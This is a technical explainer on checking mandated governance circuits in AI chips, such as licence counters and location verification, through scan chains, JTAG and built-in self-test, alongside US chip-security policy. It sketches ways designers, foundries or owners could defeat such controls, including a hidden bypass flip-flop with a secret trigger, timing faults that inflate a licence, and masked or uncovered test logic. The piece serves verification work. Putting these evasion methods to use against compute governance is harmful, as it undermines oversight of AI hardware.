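# Using Chip Test Circuits to Check Mandated Governance Features: Scan Chains, JTAG and Built-In Self-Test

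## What a governance circuit is and what an inspector must confirm

Almost every complex chip contains circuits that let the manufacturer test, soon after production, whether the billions of parts inside it work. Engineers call the practice of building in these circuits design for test, and it is decades old.

More recently, lawmakers and researchers who want to control where advanced AI chips go have proposed adding another kind of circuit, which would limit or report how or where someone uses a chip. Inspectors enforcing such a law could not tell by looking at a finished chip whether it contained a particular circuit. The test circuits might help, because they let a tester set and read values deep inside the chip through a few electrical contacts, without opening the package. How much an inspector could learn this way depends on how the chip works and on who wants the check to fail.

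### How a digital chip is built

A digital chip handles only two values, 0 and 1, which it represents as a low and a high voltage. Its smallest working part is the gate, a group of a few transistors that computes one simple function. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all of its inputs are 1; an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Gates have no memory, so a gate's output depends only on its current inputs.

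Memory comes from flip-flops. Each one stores a single bit, which can change only when a shared signal, the clock, ticks. In an AI chip, that happens more than a billion times a second. At each tick, every flip-flop takes in the value at its input and holds it until the next tick. In between, the stored bits pass through gates, and the results reach the inputs of other flip-flops in time for the next tick. This is simplified (large memory blocks work differently, and a big chip has many clocks), but most of what a processor does is repeat this cycle. This matters for testing because someone who knows the content of every flip-flop at one tick, and the signals coming in from outside, can work out what every flip-flop should hold at the next.

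The netlist is the full list of a chip's gates and flip-flops, with the wires that connect them. Software turns the netlist into a geometric layout, which is used to make the masks, the patterned plates through which a foundry (a factory that makes chips, often to other companies' designs) prints the circuit onto silicon. The netlist is about the most precise statement available of what a chip should contain. An inspector needs an agreed version, the reference netlist, because the expected result of every test comes from it.

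Scan chains link a chip's flip-flops into long lines, so that a tester can shift bits in at one end and out at the other. The JTAG port is a serial connection, defined in the IEEE 1149.1 standard, through which a tester sends commands to the test circuits. Built-in self-test, or BIST, uses on-chip circuits to generate test inputs and compress the results into one short value for checking. The chip is in test mode while circuits like these control it, and in normal mode the rest of the time, when it does the work its owner bought it for. An inspector would do much of the measuring in test mode, but the law applies to how the chip behaves in normal mode.

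### Circuits that a law might require

A governance circuit is a circuit that a law, licence or treaty requires on a chip so that the chip's use or location can be checked or limited. The most direct example is a licence check, which lets the chip run at full speed only while it holds a valid permission. An authority signs this permission with a secret cryptographic key, and it expires after a set time. If it is not renewed, the chip slows down or stops. Bill Foster, a US congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, has argued for such time-limited licences. In his 2025 talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he discussed them together with circuitry that would let a chip prove its location.

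A chip needs a key store to prove its location. In the usual scheme, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key that is meant never to leave the chip, and the server times the reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a reply within that time means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But if the owner can copy the key, a cheap computer near the server can answer for a chip on another continent. Another governance circuit, a usage meter, would count hours or operations and keep a total that the owner cannot turn back, which an inspector could compare with the owner's declaration.

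So far no law appears to require any of these on an AI chip. The nearest is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling AI chips to China, which was close to passing in early December 2026. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence authorisation act. Her unnamed sources said the changes to the bill were minimal and expected the full text within days. Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has every year for half a century.

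Until that text is out, the most detailed recent wording is in Representative Bill Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips, one that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has ended up in a forbidden country. The broad definition of that mechanism includes audits and inventories at the customer's site, periodic statements by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, and location pings that run on secure software or firmware. Commerce could therefore write a rule that requires no new circuitry on any chip.

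Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, or to apply the requirements to a company that only fabricates chips designed by others. Nor does it direct Commerce to mandate kill switches or geofencing, though it does not forbid Commerce from doing any of these things. Within two years, Commerce must assess whether the mechanisms need enhancing, including what it would cost someone to tamper with them. It may then take up to two more years to require the enhancements, so a rule that calls for new circuits could arrive as late as four years after enactment, or never.

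Huizenga offered the amendment containing these clauses to the House's defence bill, and the Senate's bill also carried a Chip Security Act, as The Korea Times reported in November in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Negotiators then had to reconcile the two bills, so anyone relying on the hardware clause or the foundry clause should check the enacted statute for both.

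Industry is also moving towards software. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies which chips a site has and where they are for Commerce Department audits. CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

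No mandated circuit exists yet for an inspector to check electrically. That could change under a proposal Foster announced in November 2026. The Chip Security Act in its present form would locate chips but not disable those found in the wrong place. The news site Infobae, retelling Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, reported that he plans a bill for the coming year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. Reuters had reported before the Act's introduction in May 2025 that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The new plan has no published text, and a licence check could in principle run entirely in firmware. But a chip's owner would have a strong reason to replace firmware that stops the chip from working, so an effective check would probably need some support in the silicon.

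### Present, correct and in force

Suppose such a law passes, and take the smallest licence check that could do anything. Four flip-flops, q3 to q0, hold a number from 0 to 15, the hours of work still permitted. A valid licence message raises the number and every hour of work lowers it by one. An OR gate combines the four bits into a signal called *live*, which is 1 as long as the number is above zero. An AND gate combines *live* with *request*, the signal that goes to 1 when the chip has a job to start. The result, *run*, lets the job begin:

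live = q3 OR q2 OR q1 OR q0

run = request AND live

A real design would have a much longer counter and a good deal of cryptography to check the licence messages, but the inspector would ask the same three questions.

The circuit is *present* if these gates and flip-flops are on this piece of silicon, connected as in the reference netlist. It is *correct* if it gives the right output for every input, so that *run* stays at 0 whenever the counter is at zero. It is *in force* if it controls the chip in normal mode, which here means no job can start by any route while *run* is 0.

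Saying only that a chip "has" the feature hides several kinds of failure. The chip may contain a flawless counter whose output wire leads nowhere. It may contain a counter that can stop the chip but never counts down, because it lacks the subtraction logic. It may even return perfect answers to a tester without containing the circuit, if something else on the chip imitates it. The circuit's presence is more or less settled when the chip leaves the foundry, but whether it is in force can change on any later day, with a new firmware version or a blown fuse.

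### Who might cheat

An inspector has to think about at least the designer, the foundry and the later owner, and they have quite different means.

The designer is in the strongest position to cheat. It writes the netlist that inspectors compare the chip against, so it can include the cheat there unless someone else reviews it. It also knows every test. Its motive might be commercial, because foreign customers dislike chips that someone else can switch off, or its own government might insist on a way around a treaty limit.

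A foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the AI chips Nvidia designs, receives the layout and could change it or leave something out. It knows less than the designer about what each part is for, which makes a subtle change harder, but it alone makes the physical chip. If the foundry clause in Huizenga's text survives, the legal duty will rest on the designer or exporter. A foundry that tampered with a mandated circuit would then not be breaking the chip-security requirement, though it might break other laws. Inspectors therefore have reason to check the silicon as well as the paperwork.

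The owner cannot redesign the chip, but has it in a private building for years and may have thousands of copies to ruin in experiments. Laboratory equipment can change the wiring of a single chip, but doing this to ten thousand is impractical, so an owner will look for easier ways to attack through the firmware, the fuses, the power supply or the test circuits. Such attacks mostly threaten the finding that the circuit is in force.

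### Accidental defects and deliberate changes

Manufacturers test chips for accidental defects, such as those caused by a speck of dust or a badly etched wire. These defects don't depend on how the chip will be tested, which makes testing manageable. The most common model assumes that a defect leaves one wire stuck permanently at 0 or at 1. The toy licence check has seven wires (four counter bits, *request*, *live* and *run*), so it can have fourteen such defects. Six test patterns catch all of them: the counter at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 with a request, and the counter at 1 without one. An engineer would report a fault coverage of 100 per cent and consider the testing complete. The number of modelled defects grows only in proportion to the number of wires, so the method still works for chips with many billions of transistors.

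Now let somebody add one flip-flop elsewhere on the chip, called *bypass*, and one extra gate:

run = request AND (live OR bypass)

As long as *bypass* is 0, this circuit passes the six patterns and all 32 combinations of counter and request, which are all the inputs the mandated circuit has. After delivery, a firmware update sets *bypass* to 1 and the licence no longer matters. An inspector who could set every flip-flop on the chip might discover this if the tests could reach the extra flip-flop. A more careful cheat would make *bypass* switch on only when a particular 64-bit word passes through some register. Trying every possible word at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

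Defects occur independently of the tests, but someone who has read the tests can design a change to pass them. Tests with high fault coverage are therefore likely to catch a defect, but that coverage gives no assurance that they will catch a deliberate change.

Test circuits are already on the chip, reach parts of it that no external pin touches, and work in seconds or minutes without destroying it. The thorough alternative is to grind the chip down layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which is slow, expensive and destructive. Querying the chip through its ordinary software is easy, but the answer comes through code that the designer or the owner may control. Electrical tests with well-chosen patterns will probably also catch a designer who simply omits the circuit or a foundry that makes a broken one, so a cheat has to build a hidden way around the test and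 risk someone finding it.

### Checking the design, then sampling the chips

Writers on AI treaties have mostly wanted inspectors to check both chip designs and finished chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors evaluate the designs and then test a few randomly selected chips after fabrication. Both steps are needed because the design review is the chance to find a *bypass* that the designer put there, and it provides the reference netlist. Testing the samples then shows, within the limits of the tests, whether the foundry made what the inspectors reviewed.

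Whether a few chips are enough depends on how the foundry cheats. If a fraction f of all chips lack the circuit, a random sample of n chips will contain at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If one chip in ten is bad, a sample of 22 gives a 90 per cent chance of including one. If one in a hundred is bad, the same chance requires a sample of 230. But a set of masks prints the same circuit on every chip, so a change to the masks shows up in the whole run and a handful of samples would include it. To evade sampling, a foundry would need a second set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for an advanced chip, and would have to keep the chips made with it out of the pool from which inspectors draw.

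Testing more chips doesn't help if the test can't detect the cheat. If the inspector's patterns miss the *bypass* flip-flop on one chip, they will miss it on all 230. Sampling at the factory also can't detect changes that owners later make to individual chips in their data centres. To find those, inspectors would have to take chips from service and retest them, which requires usable test circuits, and many manufacturers deliberately disable them.

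## Scan chains: writing and reading the inside of a chip

A chip's pins give a poor view of what its flip-flops hold. An inspector testing a licence counter through the pins alone would have to bring the counter to a chosen value and then find out what it did next. Engineers describe how hard this is with two measures. Controllability is how hard it is to set an internal signal to a desired value by applying inputs, and observability is how easily a tester can measure the signal at the outputs (Paria, Ferdous and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Test Efficiency through Automated ATPG-Aware Lightweight Scan Instrumentation*).

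Gates without flip-flops are easier to test because a tester could in principle try every combination of inputs, but this quickly becomes impractical. In their university lecture *Testing*, Chang, Huang and colleagues calculate that a block with 50 inputs would take more than three and a half years at ten million tries a second. Flip-flops make testing harder because the outputs then also depend on earlier inputs. The lecture gives the example of a three-stage counter with a defect that shows only when all three flip-flops hold 1, a state that takes eight clock ticks to reach. A 20-stage counter would need about a million.

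A real licence check would be harder still to test. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with every authorised operation. At zero, the block stops a piece of essential logic. To watch the allowance run out, a tester working through the pins would need a licence from the authority and have to use it up. That would take about half a day, since Petrie's estimates assume two licences per block per day, and the tester would see only that the chip had stopped computing properly.

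### The scan cell

A scan chain removes both difficulties for every flip-flop on it. Williams and Angell proposed the idea in 1973, according to the lecture notes *Design for Testability and Scan*. *Scan Chain Based Attacks and Countermeasures*, a 2019 survey by Li, Li and colleagues, still ranks it as the most popular systematic test technique.

To build a scan chain, the designer puts a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of its two inputs, in front of each flip-flop's input. In normal mode the multiplexer passes on the value from the gates. In test mode it passes on the value in the neighbouring flip-flop, so that the flip-flops form one long line. A flip-flop with its multiplexer is called a scan cell. In the set of standard parts that Paria and colleagues used, a scan cell takes up 31 per cent more silicon than a plain flip-flop. The multiplexer also slows the signal slightly on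 every clock tick in normal mode, so some designers leave the flip-flops on the slowest paths out of the chain, which is called partial scan.

A scan test repeats three steps. To *shift in* a pattern, the tester puts the chip in test mode and feeds one bit per clock tick into the start of the chain, while the bits already there move one place along. After one tick per cell, every flip-flop holds the value the tester chose for it. To *capture*, the tester switches the multiplexers back and applies a single tick, and each flip-flop stores what the gates have computed from the loaded values. To *shift out*, the tester returns the chip to test mode, and the captured values leave the far end one by one as the next pattern enters. A chain of L cells needs L + 1 ticks per pattern, plus L more at the end to shift out the last result.

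During the capture tick, the chip's gates do one tick of their ordinary work from a starting point the tester picked. As Pan points out in *Introduction to Test*, how the chip would normally have reached that point no longer matters, and only the logic between the flip-flops is left to test. The lecture *Design for Testability* gives figures for a small circuit of 355 gates and 21 flip-flops. Without scan, software took 1,247 seconds to work out tests that caught 89 per cent of the modelled faults. With all 21 flip-flops on a chain, it took 2 seconds to work out tests that caught all of them.

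### One pattern on a licence counter

The following example is an illustration. Eight flip-flops, c7 to c0, hold the units of work that a licence still permits. The number falls by one at every clock tick until it reaches zero, where it stays. (Counting ticks is realistic. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes licences that grant a number of clock cycles, since every AI chip can keep track of those.) A ninth flip-flop, E, holds the compute-enable line, which must be 1 for the chip to work. At each tick the gates compute:

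next = counter − 1, or 0 if the counter is already 0

E = OR of the eight bits of *next*

This way E drops to 0 on the same tick as the counter.

The scan chain runs from c7 down to c0 and then to E, which sits beside the output. The inspector wants to load 00000001 into the counter and 1 into E. The first bit to enter travels farthest, so the inspector feeds in a 1 for E, a 1 for c0 and then seven 0s, which takes nine ticks. The inspector then runs the chip for one tick in normal mode and nine more in test mode to read out the result, starting with E. The whole test takes 19 ticks, which is less than a microsecond even at a slow 20 million ticks a second.

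| | Counter (c7 to c0) | E |
|---|---|---|
| After shifting in | 00000001 | 1 |
| After one tick, healthy chip | 00000000 | 0 |
| After one tick, OR gate stuck at 1 | 00000000 | 1 |

A healthy chip returns nine 0s, but so does a chip whose scan chain has a break that always reads as 0. Testers therefore check the chain first. They shift the sequence 00110011… all the way through it, so that each cell holds a 0 after a 0, a 1 after a 0, a 1 after a 1 and a 0 after a 1. The inspector would also want a second pattern with a different answer. Loading 00000010 should give 00000001, with E still at 1.

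If the output of the OR gate is stuck at 1, the same pattern returns a 1 followed by eight 0s. Only one of the nine bits has changed, but the compute-enable line now stays on with no licence left, even though the counter runs down properly. The result also roughly locates the fault, because the subtraction works and the gate that drives E does not. The test doesn't show whether the rest of the chip responds to E in normal mode.

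Only two of the 256 possible starting values, 0 and 1, can expose the stuck gate, because E should be 0 only when the next count is zero. A tester who loaded 100 random values would have about a 46 per cent chance of missing the defect. With a 64-bit counter, random patterns would practically never find it, but a tester who knows the circuit would still need only one pattern. Random testing is therefore especially bad at catching the defect that a regulator would worry about most.

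### Fault models and the software that writes the patterns

The stuck OR gate is an example of the stuck-at model, which assumes that only one wire is stuck, at either 0 or 1. Under this assumption, the four-bit licence check has 14 possible defects, two for each of its seven wires. If several wires could fail together, a circuit with k wires would have 3ᵏ − 1 possible faults, or 2,186 for the licence check. Engineers accept the simplification because it keeps the list short.

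Real defects are more complicated than stuck-at faults. Two wires may touch, for example, or a transistor may fail to switch off. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Google, calls stuck-at faults "grossly inaccurate" as a description of real defects. Patterns written for stuck-at faults still catch many other defects, largely by luck. For one broad class of defects, the paper cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of detections cannot be explained by the values that the test metrics required.

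Some defects slow a gate without changing what it computes. The transition model covers these by assuming a line is too slow to rise from 0 to 1 or to fall from 1 to 0. In the lecture by Chang and colleagues, a chip passes its tests at 10 megahertz and fails at 100.

Such a delay in a licence counter could be worth money to the owner. When the counter goes from 128 (10000000) to 127 (01111111), every bit must flip, but c7 can flip only after a signal shows that all seven lower bits are 0. If that signal arrives late, c7 stays at 1 while the others flip, and the counter reads 255 (11111111), nearly doubling the licence. A slow scan test that loads 128 and applies one tick would miss this fault because the signal has time to settle before the tick.

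To catch the delay, the tester loads 129 and applies two ticks at the chip's full working speed. The first tick lowers the counter to 128 and starts the signal rising. The second records whether the signal arrived in time. If it did, the counter should read 127. *At-Speed Logic BIST for IP Cores* (2007) describes a clock circuit that produces these pairs of ticks.

No one writes patterns like these by hand for billions of gates. Automatic test pattern generation, or ATPG, is software that takes the netlist and a list of modelled faults and works through them. For the OR gate stuck at 1, it proceeds roughly as follows:

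1. It looks for a state in which the healthy gate would output 0, because only then does a stuck 1 make a difference. All eight bits of *next* must be 0, so c7 to c1 must be 0, while c0 may be either.
2. It looks for a path that carries the wrong value to a place where the tester can read it. Here the gate feeds straight into E, which is on the chain.
3. It simulates the pattern against the remaining faults, since one pattern usually catches many, and crosses off those it detects.

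The software then moves to the next fault. To save computation, it often starts with random patterns, which detect the easy faults, and reserves the search for the harder ones.

Some faults cannot be detected by any test pattern. If a gate only repeats what another gate already ensures, breaking it changes nothing at the outputs. Chang and colleagues note that a designer can delete such logic, but a governance circuit may repeat logic on purpose. Petrie suggests giving each security block several redundant counters, so that an attacker gains nothing by editing one wire inside the chip. With two counters, an inspector using only the chip's pins could not tell whether one had failed, because the other would still stop the chip. Through a scan chain, the inspector can load 0 into one counter and 5 into the other, a state that never occurs in normal use, and check that each can stop the chip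 on its own.

### What fault coverage counts

Fault coverage, the share of all modelled faults that a set of patterns detects, measures the quality of the set. Paria and colleagues ran a commercial ATPG tool on ten public benchmark circuits with between 729 and 63,187 gates and reported 100 per cent coverage of stuck-at faults on every one. The smallest circuit needed 186 patterns and the largest 11,734, which took 71 million clock ticks. The 100 per cent figure slightly overstates coverage, because the paper calculates it as a share of the faults that the tool detected, which excludes any fault that no pattern can reveal.

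Mitra and colleagues write, however, that coverage in industrial experiments on commercial chips is often low, because the test circuits don't reach everything or because nobody has time to raise it. They also report that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres were defective despite passing the manufacturer's tests, while the industry expects 500 at most. Some of these chips were probably sound when they left the factory, since 29 per cent of the failures that vendors analysed came from parts that had degraded in use.

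Chang and colleagues give the formula that links coverage to such escapes. If a share Y of the chips is good and the patterns have coverage T, the share of defective chips among those that pass is

DL = 1 − Y^(1−T)

If nine in ten chips are good and the tests cover 99 per cent of modelled faults, about 1,000 in every million chips that pass will be defective. At 99.9 per cent coverage, the figure is about 100. By that formula, Google's 5,000 would correspond to coverage of about 95 per cent, but the formula assumes that the modelled faults resemble the real ones, which Google's engineers dispute.

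An inspector can mostly ignore accidental escapes, because the governance circuit is such a small part of the chip. Petrie estimates that one security block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, on a chip that may have 80 billion. If defects were spread evenly across the transistors, then at Google's rate about one chip in 400 million would have a damaged block of this kind.

The same arithmetic means that a chip-wide coverage figure gives almost no evidence about the governance circuit. A manufacturer could leave a single governance block off the scan chains and still truthfully report 99.99 per cent coverage. Even if it left off all 10,000 blocks that Petrie considers, which make up about half a per cent of the chip, it could report 99.5 per cent. Inspectors should ask for the coverage of the governance circuit alone and a list of the faults that the test patterns miss.

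The fault coverage percentage doesn't account for circuits missing from the netlist or for design mistakes. The list of faults comes from the netlist, so a bypass flip-flop that someone adds later doesn't change the percentage. If the netlist describes a counter that subtracts one unit for every two hours of work when the law requires one for every hour, the expected responses contain the same mistake, and a chip that follows the netlist exactly will pass every test.

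### Compressed patterns and packets

Loading every flip-flop on a large chip takes a long time. *Design for Testability* gives the example of a chip with 10 million gates, one scan cell for every 20 gates and 16 chains that shift at 20 megahertz. Loading 10,000 patterns into it takes about 16 seconds. On the same assumptions, a chip with a thousand times as many gates would need more than four hours, and it would have only about half as many transistors as Nvidia's H100. The comparison is crude because much of an AI chip is memory, which has its own tests. Mitra and colleagues say that manufacturers regard more than several minutes per chip as impractical.

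Compression shortens this, which works because most of the bits in a pattern don't matter. The pattern for the stuck OR gate fixed seven bits and left c0 and E free, and on a big circuit far more bits are usually free. In experiments in *Embedding of Deterministic Test Data for In-Field Testing* (2013), a commercial tool generated 411 patterns of 1,720 bits each for one circuit, and only the first few patterns fixed many of their bits. A decompressor on the chip can therefore fill many short chains from a few pins. At the other end, a compactor merges the chains' outputs into fewer bits. *Embedded deterministic test*, which introduced one widely used scheme, reports that the scheme cut test data and test time by a factor of ten to a hundred.

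Compression makes it harder to access individual flip-flops. Suppose the designer of the licence counter splits its chain into three, with c7, c6 and c5 on one, c4, c3 and c2 on another, and c1, c0 and E on the last. Shifting now takes three ticks instead of nine. The simplest decompressor copies each incoming bit into all three chains, so c0, c3 and c6 always receive the same value. An inspector who tries to load 00000001 gets 01001001, which is 73. Commercial decompressors mix the incoming bits in more complex ways, so software can nearly always find an input that sets the few bits that matter, but the tester still can't choose every bit freely.

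Suppose the compactor combines the outputs of the three chains with an exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and the chip has the stuck OR gate. The inspector loads all 0s, which this decompressor can do. The result is 100 instead of 000, so something is wrong, but the wrong bit could be c5, c2 or E. If c2 and E were both wrong, the errors would cancel and the chip would pass.

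Some flip-flops receive unpredictable bits, which cause more trouble because a single one can spoil everything the compactor merges with it. *A combinatorial approach to X-tolerant compaction circuits* (2015) treats this problem mathematically. Designers often mask these flip-flops during tests so that their bits don't reach the output. Petrie's main design has a random number generator in every security block, so some masking there would be normal, and an inspector would have to check that nothing else was masked.

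Li and colleagues observe that compactors, masks and multiple chains make it harder for attackers to match output bits to particular flip-flops, for instance to read out a key. These features hinder inspectors for the same reason. Many compressed designs have a bypass mode, which joins the short chains end to end and takes the decompressor and compactor out of the path. Manufacturers avoid this mode because it is slow, but the delay hardly matters to an inspector. On the imaginary chip with a thousand times more gates, one uncompressed pattern through 16 chains takes about 1.6 seconds, so a hundred patterns aimed at the licence check take under three minutes.

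Designers divide very large chips into many blocks, or cores, each with its own scan chains. They used to connect every core's chains to particular pins of the chip. A newer method, which engineers from Siemens and Intel presented as *Streaming Scan Network* (Côté, Kassab and colleagues, 2020), sends the test data around the chip in packets over a shared bus. Semiconductor Engineering's *Packetized Scan Test Delivery* gives an example with two cores that take in 5 and 4 bits per shift. Each packet has 9 bits but the bus is only 8 bits wide, so every packet runs over into the next bus cycle and the bits for a given core sit one place further along each time. A small circuit at each core, the host node, picks out that core's bits and puts the results back on the bus.

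That article, which promotes the method, reports that Intel cut both test data and test cycles by 43 per cent. The trade blog SemiWiki gives Intel's results as ranges, 36 to 43 per cent for data and 16 to 43 per cent for cycles, so 43 per cent is the best case.

The packets rearrange the bits without merging them, so the bus itself loses no information. But a recording of the bus traffic cannot be interpreted without the configuration that told each host node which bits to take. The tester sends this configuration in advance over a separate serial network, which on most chips starts at the JTAG port. The tester can also choose which cores to test, so during an inspection it could send patterns only to the core that contains the licence check.

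### What the inspector needs beforehand

An inspector can interpret the nine 0s from the licence counter only by knowing what each position stands for and what value it should hold. This requires the reference netlist, the order of the cells and the expected responses, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

The netlist must already include the scan cells. ATPG also relies on a model of every cell type in the netlist, and these models can contain errors. *An Automated Validation Framework for Power Management and Data Retention Logic Kits* (2024) describes a case where the ATPG model of one cell type left out a behaviour of the real circuit, and the engineers noticed only at a much later stage. Such an error would make a good chip fail an inspector's test.

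The cell order often changes late in the design. *Design for Testability* explains that engineers rearrange the chain after placing the flip-flops on the chip, to shorten the wires, so an early list may be wrong for the finished product. Suppose the inspector's list has c0 and c1 the wrong way round. The inspector tries to load 1 but actually loads 2. The counter correctly goes down to 1, but the inspector reads this as 2, with E still on, so a working licence counter appears to be counting upwards. Inverters between cells, which flip every bit that passes, can also mislead an inspector who doesn't know where they are. The list should also name the flip-flops that aren't on any chain. Designers may have deliberately left out the registers that hold a location-verification key, since a chain that reaches them can expose the key.

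The expected responses come from simulating the reference netlist, and inspectors would do best to compute them with their own software. *ScanSAT* (2019) describes a protocol in which the designer scrambles the test data with a secret key, and the company that tests the chips can sort good ones from bad without learning the real patterns. An inspector in that position could confirm that a chip returned the values on the designer's list, but could not tell whether any of them came from the licence counter.

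## The JTAG port: reaching test circuits and reading a chip's identity

An inspector with the right test patterns still has to get them into the chip. Factory test machines touch many of a chip's contacts at once, but once the chip is soldered to a board, most of those contacts are out of reach or in use. Engineers designed the JTAG port for this situation, and it needs only four or five wires.

The JTAG port began as a way to test circuit boards. In the 1980s, chips started to come in packages with their connections underneath, where a probe could not reach the solder joints. European engineers formed the Joint European Test Action Group in 1985 to find another way to test these joints, and dropped "European" from the name a year later when North Americans joined. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, approved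 the group's proposal in 1990 as IEEE 1149.1.

### Four wires and sixteen states

In the 2001 edition, *Standard Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture*, IEEE (2001) requires four pins that have no other job:

- TCK is a clock for the test circuits alone. It runs separately from the chip's own clocks, so a tester can move bits in and out while the rest of the chip keeps working.
- TMS (test mode select) steers the port.
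- TDI (test data in) takes in one bit per tick of TCK.
- TDO (test data out) gives one bit back.

A fifth pin, TRST, resets the port. It is optional if the port resets itself when the chip powers on.

A small controller with 16 states sits behind the pins. At every tick of TCK it moves to one of two next states, depending on whether TMS is 0 or 1. In the Test-Logic-Reset state, the test circuits do not affect the chip's normal operation. The controller waits in Run-Test/Idle between operations, and some self-tests run in that state. The other 14 states form two matching routes of seven, one for instructions and one for data. On each route the controller can load a register with values from the chip (capture), pass bits through it from TDI to TDO (shift) and put the new contents into effect (update). The remaining states let the tester enter, pause and leave the route. Holding TMS at 1 for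 five ticks returns the controller to Test-Logic-Reset from any state, so a tester can reset it without knowing its current state.

The instruction determines which data register lies between TDI and TDO. Every compliant chip has at least two data registers. The bypass register is a single flip-flop that shortens the path through a chip the tester doesn't need to access, and the all-1s instruction always selects it. The boundary-scan register has a cell beside each signal pin. Designers may add any number of other registers and choose the codes that select them.

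An inspector therefore needs the maker's description of the port. Since 2001, IEEE has required any maker that claims compliance with its JTAG standard to supply this description in a standard format, the Boundary-Scan Description Language.

### Seeing the pins and seeing the logic

The cells of the boundary-scan register can read the signals passing through the chip's pins or take control of the pins. To check a solder joint, the tester makes one chip drive a 1 onto a wire and reads the cell at the other end. If that cell holds a 0, the joint is probably bad. Another mandatory instruction, SAMPLE, takes a snapshot of the signals at the pins while the chip keeps running normally.

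None of this reaches a licence counter, because its flip-flops don't connect directly to the chip's pins. An optional instruction called INTEST lets a tester feed values to the chip's logic through the boundary cells and step its clock, but each step requires shifting data through the whole register. If the register has 1,000 cells and the test clock runs at 20 million ticks a second, a step takes 50 microseconds, compared with about a nanosecond in normal operation. Running down the half-day allowance in Petrie's design at that speed would take nearly 70 years.

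Internal scan does reach the counter through the scan chains. But the IEEE standard doesn't specify how to build those chains and only lets designers connect them to the port as registers of their own. Pearce, Karri and Tan write in *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2023) that typical scan chains connect to the JTAG pins. They also describe how designers restrict that access, for instance by leaving the connection out of the package or by blowing fuses.

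A maker may also mark the instructions for internal scan as private, meant only for its own use, and IEEE says their operation "need not be documented". Two chips can therefore both comply with IEEE 1149.1 even if one gives a buyer access to every flip-flop and the other only to its pins. A law that required only "an IEEE 1149.1 port" would not give an inspector the right to see the governance circuit. The law would also have to require access to the internal chains and their documentation.

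For self-tests that buyers may run, the maker must publish the expected result and either an estimate of the share of stuck-at faults the test detects or a description of what it exercises. IEEE suggests rounding the estimate to the nearest 5 per cent. The rounded estimate could stay the same even if the test skipped all of Petrie's security blocks.

### Reading the identity code

Most of what an inspector can learn without the maker's help comes from a third register, which is optional and holds a 32-bit identity code. After a reset, a chip that has this register selects it automatically, so the tester can read the code without loading an instruction:

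| Ticks | TMS | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 | The controller reaches Test-Logic-Reset |
| 6 | 0 | It moves to Run-Test/Idle |
| 7 | 1 | It enters the data route |
| 8 | 0 | It reaches the capture state |
| 9 | 0 | The register loads the code, and shifting begins |
| 10 to 41 | 0, then 1 on the last tick | The tester reads 32 bits from TDO |

At 10 million ticks a second this takes about four microseconds. Suppose an invented chip returns the following code, written with the last bit to arrive on the left:

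0010 0001001000110100 00100101010 1

| Field | Bits | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | 2 | Which variant of the part this is |
| Part number | 16 | 4660 | The type of chip, numbered by its maker |
| Maker | 11 | 2, then 42 | Entry 42 on the third page of an industry list of manufacturers |
| Fixed bit | 1 | 1 | An identity register is present |

The identity register's fixed bit, a 1, comes out first. After a reset, a chip without an identity register selects its bypass register, which always starts with a 0, so a tester can tell from the first bit whether the chip has an identity register.

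Four bits of the maker field give the page in the industry list, and the count starts again after 16 pages, so a company far down the list shares its code with an earlier one. For custom chips, IEEE recommends using the manufacturer's code rather than the designer's, so a law that puts the duty on the designer could apply to a company that the code doesn't identify.

Designers often connect the TDO pin of one chip to the TDI pin of the next, so that a whole board has one port. After a reset, the tester can read the chips' codes through this port one after another. If the first and third of three chips have identity registers and the second does not, the tester reads 32 bits, a single 0 and another 32 bits. To find where the codes end, the tester feeds in a dummy code containing a maker number that IEEE forbids real chips to use, and waits for it to come out. IEEE calls this blind interrogation,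 because the tester doesn't need to know beforehand which chips are on the board.

All chips of the same type and version return the same code, so it can't distinguish a chip that the owner declared from one that replaced it. The next edition of the standard (IEEE, 2013) added an optional instruction, ECIDCODE, which reads an electronic chip identification value from a separate register. Makers can use this value to track individual chips. A regulator who wanted to rely on the instruction would have to make it compulsory.

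### Addressing one block

A large chip contains many blocks, often from different suppliers. The original port has no standard way of choosing among them, but three later standards add one.

IEEE 1500 defines a wrapper for a block inside the chip. The wrapper works like boundary scan on a smaller scale, with cells at the block's inputs and outputs and its own instruction register. If the small licence check described earlier had a wrapper, an inspector could disconnect the check from the surrounding circuits, set *request* to 1 and read *run* directly. The inspector would not learn what the rest of the chip does with *run*, because the check would be disconnected from it during the test.

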